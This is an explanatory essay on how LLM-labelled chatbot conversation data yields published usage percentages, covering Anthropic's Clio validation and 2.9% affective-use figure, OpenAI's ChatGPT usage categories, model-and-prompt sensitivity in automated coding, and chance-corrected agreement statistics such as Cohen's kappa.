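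Models can also over-apply a category whose definition is fairly clear. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), a model labelled passages of text and found more positives for several categories than the researchers expected from their hand-labelled sample. One of the researchers checked 60 positives per category and found that the model had repeatedly labelled passages that discussed a criterion as if they applied it. A model that made the same mistake with chat logs could count a teacher who asks how schools should respond to self-harm as someone at risk of it.

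Accepting false alarms makes sense for one of the purposes for which Anthropic built Clio, finding misuse that nobody had thought to look for. A cluster with a bland name like "write marketing content" is easy to scroll past. The naming prompt instead gives "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" as an example of a useful name. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that produced spam for search engines. Enforcement staff lose a little time if they open an alarming cluster and find nothing wrong, but a network they never notice keeps running.

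Enforcement staff can read the flagged conversations and discard the false alarms, but a researcher who sees only the total can't correct a published rate without knowing the precision, the share of flagged conversations that were flagged correctly. Someone has to measure that by reading conversations, so Anthropic warns against using clusters of conversations to say how common a harm is.

### Questions that failed on real traffic

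Anthropic's researchers deal with bad wording by revising their questions many times over several weeks. Its outside partners couldn't do this because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review, so they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the actual conversations.

Some questions that worked well on WildChat then produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. Anthropic attributes this to WildChat's lean toward casual and creative use. It doesn't identify the questions, but a question about user frustration, for example, might work on requests for stories and give wrong results for programmers who paste in one error message after another.

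Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's facets because it strongly suspected that a misworded prompt had produced misleading descriptions. Presumably it could not confirm this because its reviewers were reading cluster descriptions rather than conversations. They would probably have missed a misworded prompt that produced believable clusters.

To test their wording, Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations for each facet and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, which initially matched 56% of the time. They then revised the prompts until the match on the same ten conversations was 100%, so that score is weak evidence of how the prompts would perform on new ones. Ten random conversations would also miss many situations. A type of conversation that makes up 5% of WildChat would be absent from such a sample 60% of the time, and it might be much more common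 on Claude.

They next ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers spread across the available categories. Their measure was normalised entropy:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of conversations in category $i$, and $K$ is the number of categories. The result is 0 if all conversations fall into the same category and 1 if they are divided evenly among the categories. Task criticality scored 0.75. This test can detect questions that hardly distinguish between conversations, but it can't detect forced answers, so a multiple-choice version of the running question could still score very well.

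The same test led them to widen three scales from 1–5 to 1–6 to discourage Claude from defaulting to 3. A six-point scale has no middle option, so Claude has to choose a rating in the upper or lower half. That helps if it was choosing 3 by default. But if many conversations really were in the middle, or gave too little evidence for a rating, the change made the results look more informative than they were.

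### How model and prompt choices change conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model-generated labels lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They had 18 models do 37 labelling tasks from published social science, using five to seven prompts for each task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, with human labels and again with the models' labels.

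Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models about half the time. With GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, researchers would have found a difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none, and missed 32% of the differences that human labels showed. Newer models probably do better, although on some tasks even very accurate labels often led to wrong conclusions.

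Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion that results from choices such as the model or the prompt, whether or not anyone intended it. Someone who did intend it would find it easy:

| Aim | Share of hypotheses where at least one model and prompt achieved it |
|---|---|
| Show a difference where there is none | 94.4% |
| Hide a real difference | 98.1% |
| Reverse the direction of a real difference | 68.3% |

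Yet prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. The analysis compared prompts by how detailed they were and whether they included examples, and neither made much difference on average. But a researcher with 18 models and five prompts for each has 90 chances to get a false result, so one is likely to turn up. The analysis also provides little evidence about questions that presuppose their answers, such as "what went wrong?" A team that rewrites its question for weeks and stops when the categories look sensible is also choosing among many versions, even if it has no particular result in mind.

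Errors were most frequent when a result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, $p = 0.05$. Shao and colleagues report one such result across 19 countries. People less often used Claude's output directly where the government was better prepared for AI (correlation −0.46, $p = 0.049$). A slightly different prompt might well have raised that p-value above 0.05. Their finding that users in better-prepared countries more often try to understand the output is somewhat stronger, at $p = 0.018$.

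One defence is to fix the prompt and settings in advance, then run the study on the next model released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried this with seven configurations that had produced false results on an earlier model. Six of them did not produce false results on the new model.

A category's name can affect a model's answers more than its definition does. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) shuffled the definitions in three sets of political categories, so that the definition of a march might appear under the label "rally". On news reports of protests, the small open model Mistral-7B followed the new definition, as instructed, 10.75% of the time and gave the original answer 55.80% of the time. On party manifestos the figures were 3.24% and 30.25%. Extra training on examples labelled by people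 made the model more accurate on the original task, but also more likely to stick to the original meanings.

Many researchers name a category with an everyday word used in a special sense, though few would choose a name that contradicts the definition. Shao and colleagues define friction to include productive clarification, but a judge model could miss some of these clarifications and label mainly arguments and failures as friction. Larger models may follow definitions better.

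The order of the options seems to matter less, at least in one test. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that a model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that option came first in the list and about 95.3% when it came later. A gap that small matters mainly for rare categories.

Clearer definitions help labellers agree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three human coders. The recent models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, and disagreements were concentrated on the same ambiguous texts. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose both among the coders and between coders and models. The tasks came with written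 definitions and allowed "no" as an answer, so the results are a better guide to a carefully worded classifier than to an open question about what Claude did wrong.

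## How category boundaries change the published percentages

A published percentage depends on what the researcher chose to count, even when the question is well worded and the judge model answers it correctly every time. Anthropic's study of emotional conversations with Claude is a good example because the company published its definitions and prompts and described how it revised them.

### How Anthropic arrived at 2.9%

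Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that 2.9% of conversations on Claude.ai were "affective". Anthropic uses the word for personal exchanges that people enter into for emotional or psychological reasons, such as wanting counselling, advice about a relationship, or company. The team started with 4,459,238 conversations, a random sample from free and Pro accounts over 13 days in April 2025, and narrowed them down in three steps:

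1. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether each conversation was mainly content creation, such as a cover letter, a translation or a short story. The team dropped those that were.
2. For the rest, the same model picked every category that applied from a list of six: psychotherapy or counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic roleplay and sexual roleplay. Conversations that fitted only "other" dropped out.
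3. The team removed roleplay with fewer than four messages from the user, on the grounds that anything shorter isn't really interactive.

After exclusions, 131,484 conversations remained, most of them interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes two pilots on WildChat that led to these boundaries. The first sample was full of advertisements for coaching businesses and edits to fiction, so the team excluded content creation. It had planned separate categories for psychotherapy and counselling, but merged them because Claude's labels overlapped so much. The people who checked the labels also found it hard to agree on one topic per conversation, so the team allowed several.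 For example, a user with a difficult colleague might want advice on handling the colleague, coaching on getting promoted, and help with burnout in the same conversation.

Merging two categories doesn't change the total, since any conversation that fit either one fits the merged one. Allowing several labels per conversation raises the total, because a mostly technical conversation that includes some relationship advice now counts as affective. It also enlarges the individual categories. In every category except sexual roleplay, most conversations were also labeled as interpersonal advice. If each conversation had received only one label, many companionship conversations might have counted as advice instead. The figure of under 0.5% is therefore fairly inclusive, which makes it more believable that companionship is a small share of Claude conversations.

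Anthropic also checked whether the six categories missed many emotionally significant conversations. It separately asked Claude whether each of 116,015 conversations that weren't content creation was emotionally significant to the user. The categories included 86% of the conversations Claude judged significant. The other 14% often concerned medical information, dream interpretation or the analysis of poetry, which Anthropic deliberately excludes because it regards them as information-seeking.

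By Anthropic's own numbers, the emotionally significant conversations left out of the categories can't have changed the published 2.9% much. If the categories hold 86% of such conversations, the missing 14% amount to at most about a sixth of what the categories hold, and adding them all would raise the figure to about 3.4%. But the check was lenient, because its question about emotional significance lists mental health, relationship problems, personal growth and sexual themes, which nearly repeats the categories. Both counts also leave out people whose messages show no emotion for Claude to detect, such as a frightened person who types a flat question about a blood test.

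Excluding content creation may matter more, but the coverage check can't measure its effect because the team had already removed those conversations. The team excluded them from the numerator but not the denominator. If, say, 40% of all conversations were content creation, affective conversations would be 2.9% of the total but 4.9% of the conversations that weren't content creation.

The counts also include some conversations that the definitions exclude. The definition of counselling rules out writing case summaries and other work about therapy, yet Anthropic's description of the counselling conversations mentions people who used Claude to write clinical documentation and draft assessment materials. Either the classifier mislabelled these conversations or the boundary was looser in practice than in the written definition.

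For the human check, three raters practised on 11 conversations and then independently labelled a total of 100, all from users who had agreed to share them. People and Claude agreed 93.9% of the time on content creation and 84.3% on conversation type, the lowest of the three rates Anthropic reports. It's hard to turn 84.3% into a margin of error for the 2.9% headline figure because Anthropic doesn't separate the disagreements that affect the headline from those that don't. If a person labels a conversation "coaching", the 2.9% stays the same when Claude labels it "counselling" but changes when Claude labels it "other".

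The study's more reassuring findings depend on boundaries too. Claude pushed back in under 10% of the supportive conversations, and users' language became slightly more positive between their first three messages and their last three. Anthropic measured that change only where the user had sent at least six messages, which excludes anyone who gave up after two bad replies. The classifier also had to rate tone and ignore subject, and its instructions give "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment. This is a defensible way to measure tone, but readers who see "increasing positivity" will probably think people felt better. Anthropic does say that it can't claim lasting emotional benefits, and that people may state a problem at the start and discuss it more neutrally later.

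### The same conversations with four different lines

Suppose a sample of 1,000 conversations contains 20 counselling conversations, 15 requests for interpersonal advice, 25 medical questions from worried people and 40 personal letters. The rest are about topics such as code and homework. A researcher wants to publish the share that is emotional.

| What counts as emotional | Conversations | Share |
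|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 20 | 2% |
| Counselling and interpersonal advice | 35 | 3.5% |
| The same, plus worried medical questions | 60 | 6% |
| The same, plus personal letters | 100 | 10% |

The judge model makes no mistakes in any row, but the highest figure is five times the lowest. Human labellers using the same definition would assign the same labels in every row.

Anthropic's rules would include the first two groups and exclude most of the medical questions. The letters are harder to classify. The first prompt lists help with a personal letter to a friend as an example of something that isn't content creation, so it would not exclude a letter. The second prompt assigns "composing comforting messages for others" to "other", so a letter of condolence would be excluded, while a letter meant to patch up a quarrel might well count as interpersonal advice. Depending on the letters, the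 same rules could give anything from 3.5% to 7.5% in this example.

### Why OpenAI's figure isn't a second measurement of the same thing

Later in 2025, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) reported a count that appeared to support Anthropic's finding. The study sorted messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans into 24 topics. The topic closest to Anthropic's subject, "relationships and personal reflection", accounted for 1.9% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Games and role-play accounted for another 0.4%.

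The two companies asked different questions, though. OpenAI tells its classifier to select "the capability the user is clearly interested in", based on the last message. If someone pastes in a painful email to an ex-husband and asks for a calmer version, the message counts as writing because the user wants editing.

| | Anthropic's "affective" | OpenAI's "relationships and personal reflection" |
|---|---|---|
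| Share | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Unit | Conversations | Messages |
| Labels for each | One or more | One |
| Worried medical question | Mostly left out | Health and self-care, under "Practical Guidance" |
| Personal letter | Depends on the letter | Under "Writing" |
| Coaching for personal growth | Included | Probably how-to advice, under "Practical Guidance" |

Most of these differences in definition should raise Anthropic's figure, since it includes coaching and counts a conversation even if the emotional part is secondary. OpenAI's share might have passed 2.9% under Anthropic's definition.

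OpenAI's study also includes a much larger number that a reader could take for emotional use. A second classifier sorted messages by intent into "Asking", "Doing" and "Expressing", and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives Expressing as 11% of usage. The prompt defines Expressing only as neither asking for information nor asking the chatbot to perform a task, so a bare "thanks" counts. But OpenAI's current data page describes Expressing as when a user "expresses views or feelings to ChatGPT", which sounds far more personal than the prompt's definition.

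Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in their own *How People Use ChatGPT*, defined Expressing more literally, as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and put the leftovers in a separate "Other" category. They collected 202,590 conversations by paying 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their ChatGPT histories. By early 2026, their classifier labelled about a fifth of conversations as Expressing.

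When one of them labelled 194 conversations by hand, the classifier's precision for Expressing turned out to be 0.35 and its recall 0.78. Those rates allow a rough correction:

$$\text{true share} \approx \frac{\text{flagged share} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}} = \frac{20\% \times 0.35}{0.78} \approx 9\%$$

The false alarms are understandable, because hardly any of the Expressing conversations consisted only of emotional expression. One of the researchers read 100 from each country and found that people described their situation and then asked for something. One user, for example, listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. How such conversations are classified makes the difference between 3.5% and 6% in the table above. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella conclude that the disclosure and the request can't be separated, because the disclosure is what the request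 is about. These conversations fit both categories, so a better classifier won't settle which one they belong in.

People also disagree when they apply OpenAI's topics. Chatterji and colleagues compared their labels with human ones (Harvard Gazette, 2025). Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical blog post on the study, says this check used 149 WildChat conversations and that the human labellers reached a kappa of only 0.46 with one another on topics. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement can be higher on narrower material. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), which covers requests for advice, two people reached 0.70 with 25 topics and 0.72 with seven. Agreement between the model and people was lower, at about 0.61 with seven topics and 0.55 to 0.57 with 25. Merging categories, as Anthropic did, therefore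 probably makes the labels a little more reliable.

Anthropic doesn't design Claude for companionship and trains it to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay. It says the share of such roleplay, under 0.1%, reflects that training. Even a perfect count on Claude.ai would therefore depend on both what people want and what the product allows. The same definitions might give quite different results on an app built for roleplay.

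Isolating the effect of users would require running the same classifier over both companies' conversations and labelling the same unit, either messages or whole conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella come closest, since they applied OpenAI's topics to their own participants, but they labelled whole conversations, while OpenAI labels messages. They also found that 18.5% of Indian conversations were for work, against 27% of ChatGPT messages globally, and they attribute the gap to a younger sample with more students. That is plausible, but the unit and the definition of work also differ. The 18.5% comes from Anthropic's prompt, which has a separate category for coursework, and the 27% comes from OpenAI's yes-or-no question about work.

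The level of detail in a taxonomy can change a comparison even when the users, data and method stay the same. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella clustered conversations without fixed topics, the health cluster held 8.0% of Indian conversations and 9.2% of Brazilian ones. When they then grouped the clusters into ten broad themes by matching keywords in the cluster names, health became 10.1% in India and 17.3% in Brazil. Someone could cite the same paper to claim that Brazilians use ChatGPT for health about as much as Indians do, or that they use it far more.

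### Messages, conversations and people

Anthropic counts conversations and OpenAI counts messages, so the two figures would differ even if the definitions and the users were identical. Suppose 29 of 1,000 conversations are affective and the other 971 contain four user messages each. The affective conversations would account for 8.2% of user messages if they contained 12 each, but only 1.5% if they contained two each.

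OpenAI's announcement mixes conversations and messages as units. It describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, but reports topics as shares of "conversations" and intents as shares of "messages". *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article about the study, puts the sample at 1.58 million messages, drawn from over 1.1 million conversations. In a random sample of messages, a long conversation is more likely to appear than a short one.

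Going from conversations to people makes a bigger difference. Suppose everyone has ten conversations in some period and 2.9% of all these conversations are affective. If a small group has nothing but affective conversations, that group is 2.9% of people. If no one has more than one, the affective conversations belong to 29% of people. Both fit the published percentage. If each conversation independently had a 2.9% chance of being affective, the share of people with at least one in $n$ conversations would be

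$$1 - (1 - 0.029)^n$$

which is about 25% for ten conversations and 77% for fifty.

Surveys, which count people, give higher figures. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites several: 16% of US adults said they had used AI for social companionship, 24% reported using chatbots for mental health, and an estimated 8% of UK adults use AI for "emotional purposes" each week. These figures cover any chatbot, and the US ones include anyone who has ever used one for that purpose. They don't contradict the 2.9%, so a company can't use the 2.9% to show that the survey figures are too high.

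The wording of a survey question also affects the published percentages. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Among those who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Part of the gap must come from who agreed to share. The study also reports that 47.8% of people with a different main reason had a companion-like conversation. This is consistent with the 92.9% figure only if most sharers came for companionship or the two figures use different definitions. Still, asking about a "main reason" and counting anything that happened "at least once" would produce very different percentages for almost any habit.

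Both companies' results have turned into statements about people anyway. United Nations University cites the 1.9% of messages and concludes that "most users treat ChatGPT as a tool, not a friend". In summarizing its 2.9% figure, Anthropic adds that most people primarily use AI for work tasks and content creation. Both statements may be true, but a share of messages or conversations can't establish either. Anthropic briefly looked at users and found no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any affective category, which shows that a few heavy users didn't produce the result. The number of people who have such conversations is still unknown, and Anthropic says it did no user-level analysis.

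### Are the categories found or made?

Better research could identify one of these percentages as correct only if there were a fact about which conversations are emotional, independent of anyone's definition.

*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) is the usual reference for the view that people make categories and then forget having made them. Its cases include the international classification of diseases and the classification of people by race under apartheid, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary. Bowker and Star claim that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another" (quoted on Morville's web page of excerpts, also titled *Sorting Things Out*). They consider this inescapable and not bad in itself, but dangerous. People can also forget how the category behind a percentage was defined. When someone repeats that 2.9% of Claude conversations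 are affective, a reader can't tell from that sentence that a frightened question about a biopsy probably wasn't counted.

*Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) is about boxes such as "none of the above" and the many reasons things end up in them. Anthropic's "other" is an ordinary residual category. OpenAI's "Expressing" is also residual, because the prompt defines it by what it isn't, but it is unusual in having a name that suggests feelings.

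Categories that people make can still be useful, and the best place to draw a boundary depends on the purpose. If Anthropic wants to know whether users are growing attached to Claude, it makes sense to leave out medical questions, but a health service would need to include them if it wanted to know how many frightened patients ask a chatbot before they see a doctor.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) offers a way to judge a category without first settling whether it exists in nature. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) explains this framework using concepts like "employee quality," which nobody can observe directly. A researcher has to connect such a concept to something observable, and a mismatch between the two can cause harm. For example, an employer who measures quality by past salary will build existing pay gaps into the measure. "Affective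 use" can't be observed directly either, and Anthropic tries to connect it to text through the prompts.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists the framework's tests of construct validity, and Anthropic's category does better on some than on others. Content validity requires a measure to cover every relevant part of the concept. The 86% is evidence that the category does this, though it comes from a question very similar to the categories themselves. Convergent validity requires agreement with other measures of the same concept. The low rates for ChatGPT are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because the definitions differ so much. Discriminant validity requires that the measure not pick up something else, but the category sometimes does, as the clinical paperwork under counselling shows. The largest gap is in predictive validity, which requires the measure to predict something observable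 that should accompany the concept. Anthropic didn't follow users over time, so nobody knows whether the people in the 2.9% are lonelier than other users or more dependent on Claude.

One way to reduce the problem is to classify people's actions rather than their motives. In *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025) sorted 1,193 public chatbot conversations by what the user was asking the system to do, and arrived at 57 types of request. They chose this approach because the same action can come from very different motives, which a log often doesn't reveal. They also warn that model-generated taxonomies tend to fit one body of data and make it hard to compare systems. Anthropic's definition depends on motive because it requires emotional or psychological needs. A taxonomy of actions would be easier to apply consistently, but it would count the biopsy question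 as information-seeking and couldn't answer Anthropic's question.

### When a fixed boundary can still track change

Conventional boundaries can be useful. Official unemployment figures usually leave out people who have stopped looking for work. That choice is debatable, but economists still learn a lot when the figure doubles. Similarly, a company could admit that the 2.9% figure depends on its definitions, keep them fixed, and report the trend. OpenAI (2026) says it wants its regular data releases to become "a consistent time series", and the releases use the same prompts as the 2025 study.

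This is a good reply, and it's usually enough for large changes in broad categories, but it applies only to the category as it was defined. Suppose that a year later the sample of 1,000 conversations contains 30 counselling conversations, 15 requests for interpersonal advice, 15 worried medical questions and 30 personal letters.

| What counts as emotional | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
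| Counselling | 2% | 3% |
| Counselling and interpersonal advice | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, plus worried medical questions | 6% | 6% |
| The same, plus personal letters | 10% | 9% |

Even with every category boundary fixed, "emotional use" rose by half, stayed level or fell, depending on which categories the term covered. A trend in counselling is a sound finding if the report calls it counselling rather than "emotional use".

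A fixed definition also needs a fixed error rate. If $p$ is the true share, $r$ the recall and $e$ the rate of false alarms among all other conversations, the classifier flags a share of

$$f = r\,p + e\,(1 - p)$$

As long as recall $r$ and the false-alarm rate $e$ don't change, the flagged share $f$ moves in the same direction as the true share $p$, but by less. If the true share stays at 9% and recall at 0.78, but false alarms rise from 2% to 14% of the other conversations, the flagged share rises from about 9% to about 20%.

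Misclassification could account for part of the growth in Expressing that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report. They ran one classifier with one prompt over three years of conversations and found that Expressing rose by 13.7 percentage points between the same users' first three active months and their last three. So neither a new definition nor an influx of new users explains the rise. But if people had begun to add more personal background to ordinary requests, the classifier would have labelled more of those requests Expressing, while a human reader would still have labelled them Asking. Hand-labelling an early and a late sample separately would show whether the classifier's precision had fallen. Even if the growth is real, the researchers can't tell whether users learned that sharing more gets better answers or whether newer models prompt them to share more.

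The trend can also change because the set of messages covered by the data changes. OpenAI's public data leave out Codex, its coding agent, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that Codex is likely drawing technical work away. Shares add up to 100%, so when one kind of message leaves the data, the shares of the others rise. If a tenth of all messages moved to a product outside the data, a topic with the same number of messages as before would rise from 3% to 3.3%. Publishing absolute counts alongside the shares would make this easy to spot.

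A new judge model can also change which conversations are counted, and sometimes companies change the category itself. University of Michigan's *People Are Asking AI Models for Life Advice* reports Anthropic's 2026 finding that around 6% of Claude conversations sought personal guidance, but that category includes health and personal finance, so the increase from 2.9% to 6% isn't evidence of growth. Statistical agencies usually handle a change of definition by running the old and new versions side by side for a while. Anthropic still has the prompts from April 2025 and could run them on a current sample with both the old judge model and a new one.

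## How human coding is used to check the labels

Once a company has settled its definitions, it needs to know whether the judge model applies them correctly. Researchers check this in three ways:

- People see a conversation together with the model's label and say whether the label fits.
- People label conversations without seeing the model's labels, and the researchers compare the two sets.
- Researchers compare the labels with a fact from outside the conversation, such as how long a task really took.

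All three can end up in a paper as "accuracy" or "agreement", but people are much more likely to approve a model's label than to choose the same label on their own. For example, Shah and colleagues' annotators disagreed about how to label a question about Washington's income tax. Someone who sees it labelled "information retrieval" would probably approve, and someone who sees it labelled "learning" might too. Two models that label such questions in opposite ways could therefore both score close to 100% and still produce very different shares of learning.

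Approval also covers only the labels the model assigned. If reviewers read 50 conversations labelled "counselling" and accept them all, they still don't know how many counselling conversations the model labelled "health". And a plausible label may influence how a reviewer reads an ambiguous conversation.

Shah and colleagues used both methods with GPT-4. In an approval check, they accepted 95 of its 100 labels. In another part of the study, people labelled 124 conversations independently, and GPT-4 matched the majority label on 95 of them, or 77%. The data and the categories differed, so not all of the gap comes from the method of checking. But a reader who saw only the 95% approval rate would probably expect GPT-4 to match independent labels more than 77% of the time.

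### Anthropic's checks on Clio

In most of the validation that Tamkin and colleagues published for Clio in 2024, human reviewers judged whether to approve Clio's output. Some results are reported separately for ordinary conversations and for "concerning" ones, which are either real conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged or artificial ones on harmful topics.

| What they checked | How | Ordinary | Concerning |
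|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of 200 conversations | Approval | 93% accurate | 98% accurate |
| Harmfulness scores for the same 200 | Comparison with people's scores | Rank correlation of 0.84 for both groups together | |
| Names of 183 small clusters | Approval | 99% accurate | 96% accurate |
| 5,904 assignments of conversations to those clusters | Approval | About 97% clearly belonged, across both groups | |
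| Names of the broader clusters above them | Approval | 95% accurate | 99% accurate |
| About 39,000 artificial chats | Comparison with known topics | 94% correct | 84% correct |

Raters judged 96% of the summaries accurate across 200 conversations, half of which had been flagged. The 93% figure for the other 100 is a better guide to everyday traffic, but with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The raters judged "whether the summary accurately reflects the exchange", and a vague summary can pass that test.

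Errors can also accumulate across steps. For ordinary conversations, 93% of summaries were accurate, about 97% of assignments looked right, and 95% of the broader names fitted. If the errors were independent, about 86% of conversations would pass through all three steps without an error. This figure is rough because a summary that leaves out a minor request can still lead to the right cluster.

For harmfulness, people and Claude scored the conversations from 1 to 5. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly they ordered the conversations, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. Tamkin and colleagues chose it because they use the scores only to compare conversations. It would be the wrong measure for checking a published rate, because if Claude scored every conversation one point higher than people did, the correlation would be perfect but many more conversations would cross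 any fixed threshold for "harmful". The sample probably also raised the correlation, because it's fairly easy to rank conversations when half are random and half have already been flagged.

The artificial chats come closest to a test with known answers. People chose the broad topics, 20 ordinary and 18 concerning. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful divided these into narrower topics, and Claude then wrote the users' messages and the replies, in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without access to their topics. The researchers then gave Clio the list of correct broad topics and had it assign each cluster to one. It put 94% of the ordinary chats under the right topic, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy varied little by language, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

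This is good evidence that the summaries and small clusters preserve the topic of a clear conversation. It's weaker evidence about real users' conversations, because Claude wrote every chat to fit a topic. Conversations are harder to classify when people type half a sentence about a GPU or change the subject after ten messages. Clio also didn't have to invent the broad categories in this test. When it did invent them, the researchers compared the results with the true topics by eye and found most of them sensible. But Clio put many questions about geopolitics in "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", which is a poor fit.

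Tamkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why accuracy was lower, at 84%, on concerning chats. Claude is evasive about such material, which probably made it worse at both writing the chats and interpreting them. Some categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. An error rate of 16% is high for the kind of content that safety claims depend on.

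As Anthropic warned in 2026, all these accuracy figures come from facets about the topic of a conversation. A study of how often Claude was sycophantic, or how often users felt frustrated, can't rely on the 96% figure and needs its own check. The checks also used the 2024 Claude 3 and 3.5 models, while later studies use newer ones.

### Cohen's kappa

When people label conversations independently, the obvious statistic is the share on which they agree. For rare categories it is nearly useless, because two people who flag almost nothing will agree on almost everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

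$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of conversations on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each coder flagged conversations at random but kept their own overall rate of flagging.

Suppose two coders look for talk of self-harm in 1,000 conversations. Each flags 50, and 20 of these are the same conversations. They disagree on 60, because each flagged 30 that the other didn't, so they agree on 940 and $p_o$ is 0.94. By luck, both would flag $0.05 \times 0.05$, or 0.25%, and both would pass over $0.95 \times 0.95$, or 90.25%. That makes $p_e$ equal to 0.905, so

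$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37$$

These two coders have a raw agreement of 94%, but when one flags a conversation, the other is more likely than not to disagree. The table compares this case with three others.

| Coder A flags | Coder B flags | Both flag | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 20 | 94% | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| 50 | 80 | 50 | 97% | 0.75 |
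| 500 | 500 | 470 | 94% | 0.88 |

In the second row, coder B never flags anything, perhaps without reading the material, yet raw agreement is higher than in the first row. The last row has the same raw agreement as the first, but the category is common, so the agreement means much more. Anthropic's 93.9% agreement on content creation in its 2025 study is a raw figure, so it's hard to interpret without knowing how common content creation was in the checked sample.

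Kappa indicates whether two coders pick the same conversations, but not whether they would report the same percentage. In the first row, both coders would report a rate of 5%, even though they mostly flagged different conversations. In the third row, kappa is twice as high, but coder A would report 5% and coder B would report 8%. Researchers commonly call a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement, and the third row falls in that range even though coder B's rate is 60% higher than coder A's. A study that publishes a percentage should therefore also compare the coders' totals.

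### Human agreement as a ceiling

No single kappa threshold suits every task, so researchers usually compare the model's agreement with human coders to the coders' agreement with one another. If two trained coders reach a kappa of only 0.7 on a set of categories, it seems unreasonable to require 0.9 between the model and a coder.

Shah and colleagues followed this approach with their five user intents. After they revised the definitions, two annotators labelled 124 new conversations and reached a kappa of 0.76. A third annotator then joined, and the researchers compared GPT-4's labels with the majority label. They report a kappa of 0.72, which would mean GPT-4 agreed with the majority almost as closely as the first two annotators agreed with each other. However, the kappa calculated from the counts in the paper is only about 0.66, so either the counts or the reported kappa must be wrong.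 The paper reports kappas of 0.69 and 0.65 for the open models Mistral and Hermes.

*How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, the 2026 study of requests for advice, found a clearer gap between how often people agreed with each other and how often the model agreed with them. One of its researchers and a paid outside annotator labelled the topics of 100 requests without seeing the model's labels. The two people agreed on 76 requests, and the model agreed with each person on 67. With only 100 requests, each kappa (agreement corrected for chance) has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

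In *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor*, Hashmi and Rebello (2026) had a model write a short free-text label for each of 2,874 student messages and then merged similar labels into 357 categories. One expert independently wrote labels for 287 of the messages. After the researchers mapped both sets of labels onto the categories, agreement was 84%, with a kappa of 0.78.

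| Study | Labels | Between people | Between people and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 5 intents | 0.76 | 0.72 reported, about 0.66 from the printed counts |
| *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* | 7 topics | 0.72 | 0.61 with each person |
| The same study | 25 topics | 0.70 | 0.55 and 0.57 |
| Hashmi and Rebello | 357 categories | Not measured | 0.78 |

The last row shows the highest agreement between a person and a model, but it's the hardest to interpret. Without a second expert's labels, we can't tell whether two experts would have agreed at 0.95 or at 0.6. The sample also had fewer messages than there were categories, so at least 70 categories can't have appeared in the expert's labels. A raw agreement of 84% with a kappa of 0.78 implies that chance alone would produce 27% agreement. That's far too high for 357 categories when the largest holds 8.3% of messages, so the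 researchers may have computed kappa on a coarser grouping.

In the advice study, going from seven topics to 25 reduced the model's agreement more than the two people's, so a company that publishes a detailed breakdown shouldn't rely on an agreement figure calculated for a broad one.

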